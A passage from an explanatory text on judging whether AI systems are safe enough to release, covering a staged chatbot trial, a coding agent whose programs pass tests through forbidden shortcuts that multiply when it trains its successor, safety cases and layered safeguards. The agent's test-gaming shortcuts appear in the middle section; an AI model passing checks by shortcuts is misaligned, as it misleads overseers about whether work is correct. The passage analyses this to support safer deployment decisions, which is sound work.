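The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that 12 weeks with this version caused no measurable loss of average well-being among adults. The company could release the chatbot to adults for 12 weeks while continuing to measure the people in the trial. Those people are 12 weeks ahead of everyone else, so their 24-week results will be ready when the release period ends. If the results are good, the company can extend the release for another 12 weeks, and nobody outside the trial will use the chatbot for longer than the company has tested it.

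This arrangement works only if the company would actually end the release. It should therefore decide in advance what result would make it do so and how it would withdraw the chatbot gradually. It should also keep ratings out of training and look separately for severe harm among the heaviest users. If a small group is getting much worse, the company should withdraw the chatbot even if the average result is good. The comparison will become less informative over time as people in the other group start using similar chatbots.

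### An agent that helps train its successor

A software company has an agent that writes programs and wants to train each new version on the programs that pass the company's automatic tests. Some programs pass by taking a forbidden shortcut. An independent check of 100,000 tasks finds 50 shortcuts, below the company's limit of 100. This evidence is enough to justify using this version for similar work, provided people can review and undo what it does.

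The company can infer almost nothing about the next version from this evidence. It therefore retrains the agent three times in a sealed environment, each time using only the previous version's accepted programs. The number of shortcuts per 100,000 tasks rises to 250, then 410, then 538. The loop gain is about 0.8, so the number should eventually level off at around 1,050, more than ten times the company's limit.

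Even that forecast is uncertain. Allowing for chance, the gain could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.35, and at 1 or more the process would never level off. It is therefore unresolved whether the process will stabilise, but the claim that it will stay within the limit is refuted, because the first retrained version already exceeded it.

The company can still release the current version if it keeps the agent's programs out of training. That permission should expire whenever the model changes. The company could also try training on a smaller share of the agent's work. If that share is a quarter and the gain falls in proportion, the highest estimate of the gain falls from 1.35 to about 0.34. The level could still be unacceptable with a low gain, so the company would need to test each successor separately.

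Keeping programs out of the company's own training data also doesn't stop other developers from using public ones. The company could limit the agent to private projects until it can better measure that effect. The verdict is therefore to allow the agent but forbid automatic retraining, which is more useful than a single verdict on the whole plan.

### When observation can't settle it

Evidence about how a system works can help when a harm is too rare or slow to count. An engineer who examined the sepsis tool's inputs could have seen that one of them depended on a doctor already suspecting the disease. Testing the tool on more patients from the same records would only have made the misleading accuracy figure more precise. In the refund example, the server check is reassuring partly because the model cannot change it.

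An explanation based on a system's mechanism can be wrong because people can misunderstand that mechanism or overlook another one. Large AI models are harder to inspect than a list of inputs, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that methods for catching faults like the one in the sepsis tool aren't yet good enough. An explanation of why a system should be safe is most useful when it predicts something that a short test could contradict.

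A safety case is a structured argument that uses different kinds of evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the companion chatbot, the main claim might depend on smaller claims that children can't get access, that well-being doesn't fall, and that the company can withdraw the product without harming people who are attached to it. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer who doubts the age check can then see which conclusion would fail if the check did.

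OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A new model may have abilities that its safety case doesn't account for. The company writing the safety case also wants a particular conclusion, so someone independent should try to find flaws in it. Even then, a well-organized argument can make a weak assumption look better supported than it is.

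Companies can limit exposure without predicting every harm. OpenAI suggests doing this by using restricted environments, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing something an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Companies can also combine several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, but safeguards often share a weakness. If one fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both fail 2% of the time if their failures are independent. Srivastava notes that the figure could be as high as 10% if they are not.

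Another weakness of small trials is that limiting their size reduces what the company learns as well as the harm. By the rule of three, if the first trial caused no cases of harm, a second trial ten times as large could still cause up to about 30 on average, and one twice as large could cause about six. A company can choose how much to expand each trial based on how many cases it could repair. If even one case would be unacceptable, the earlier trial alone can't justify any expansion, since repeating it at the same size could still cause about three.
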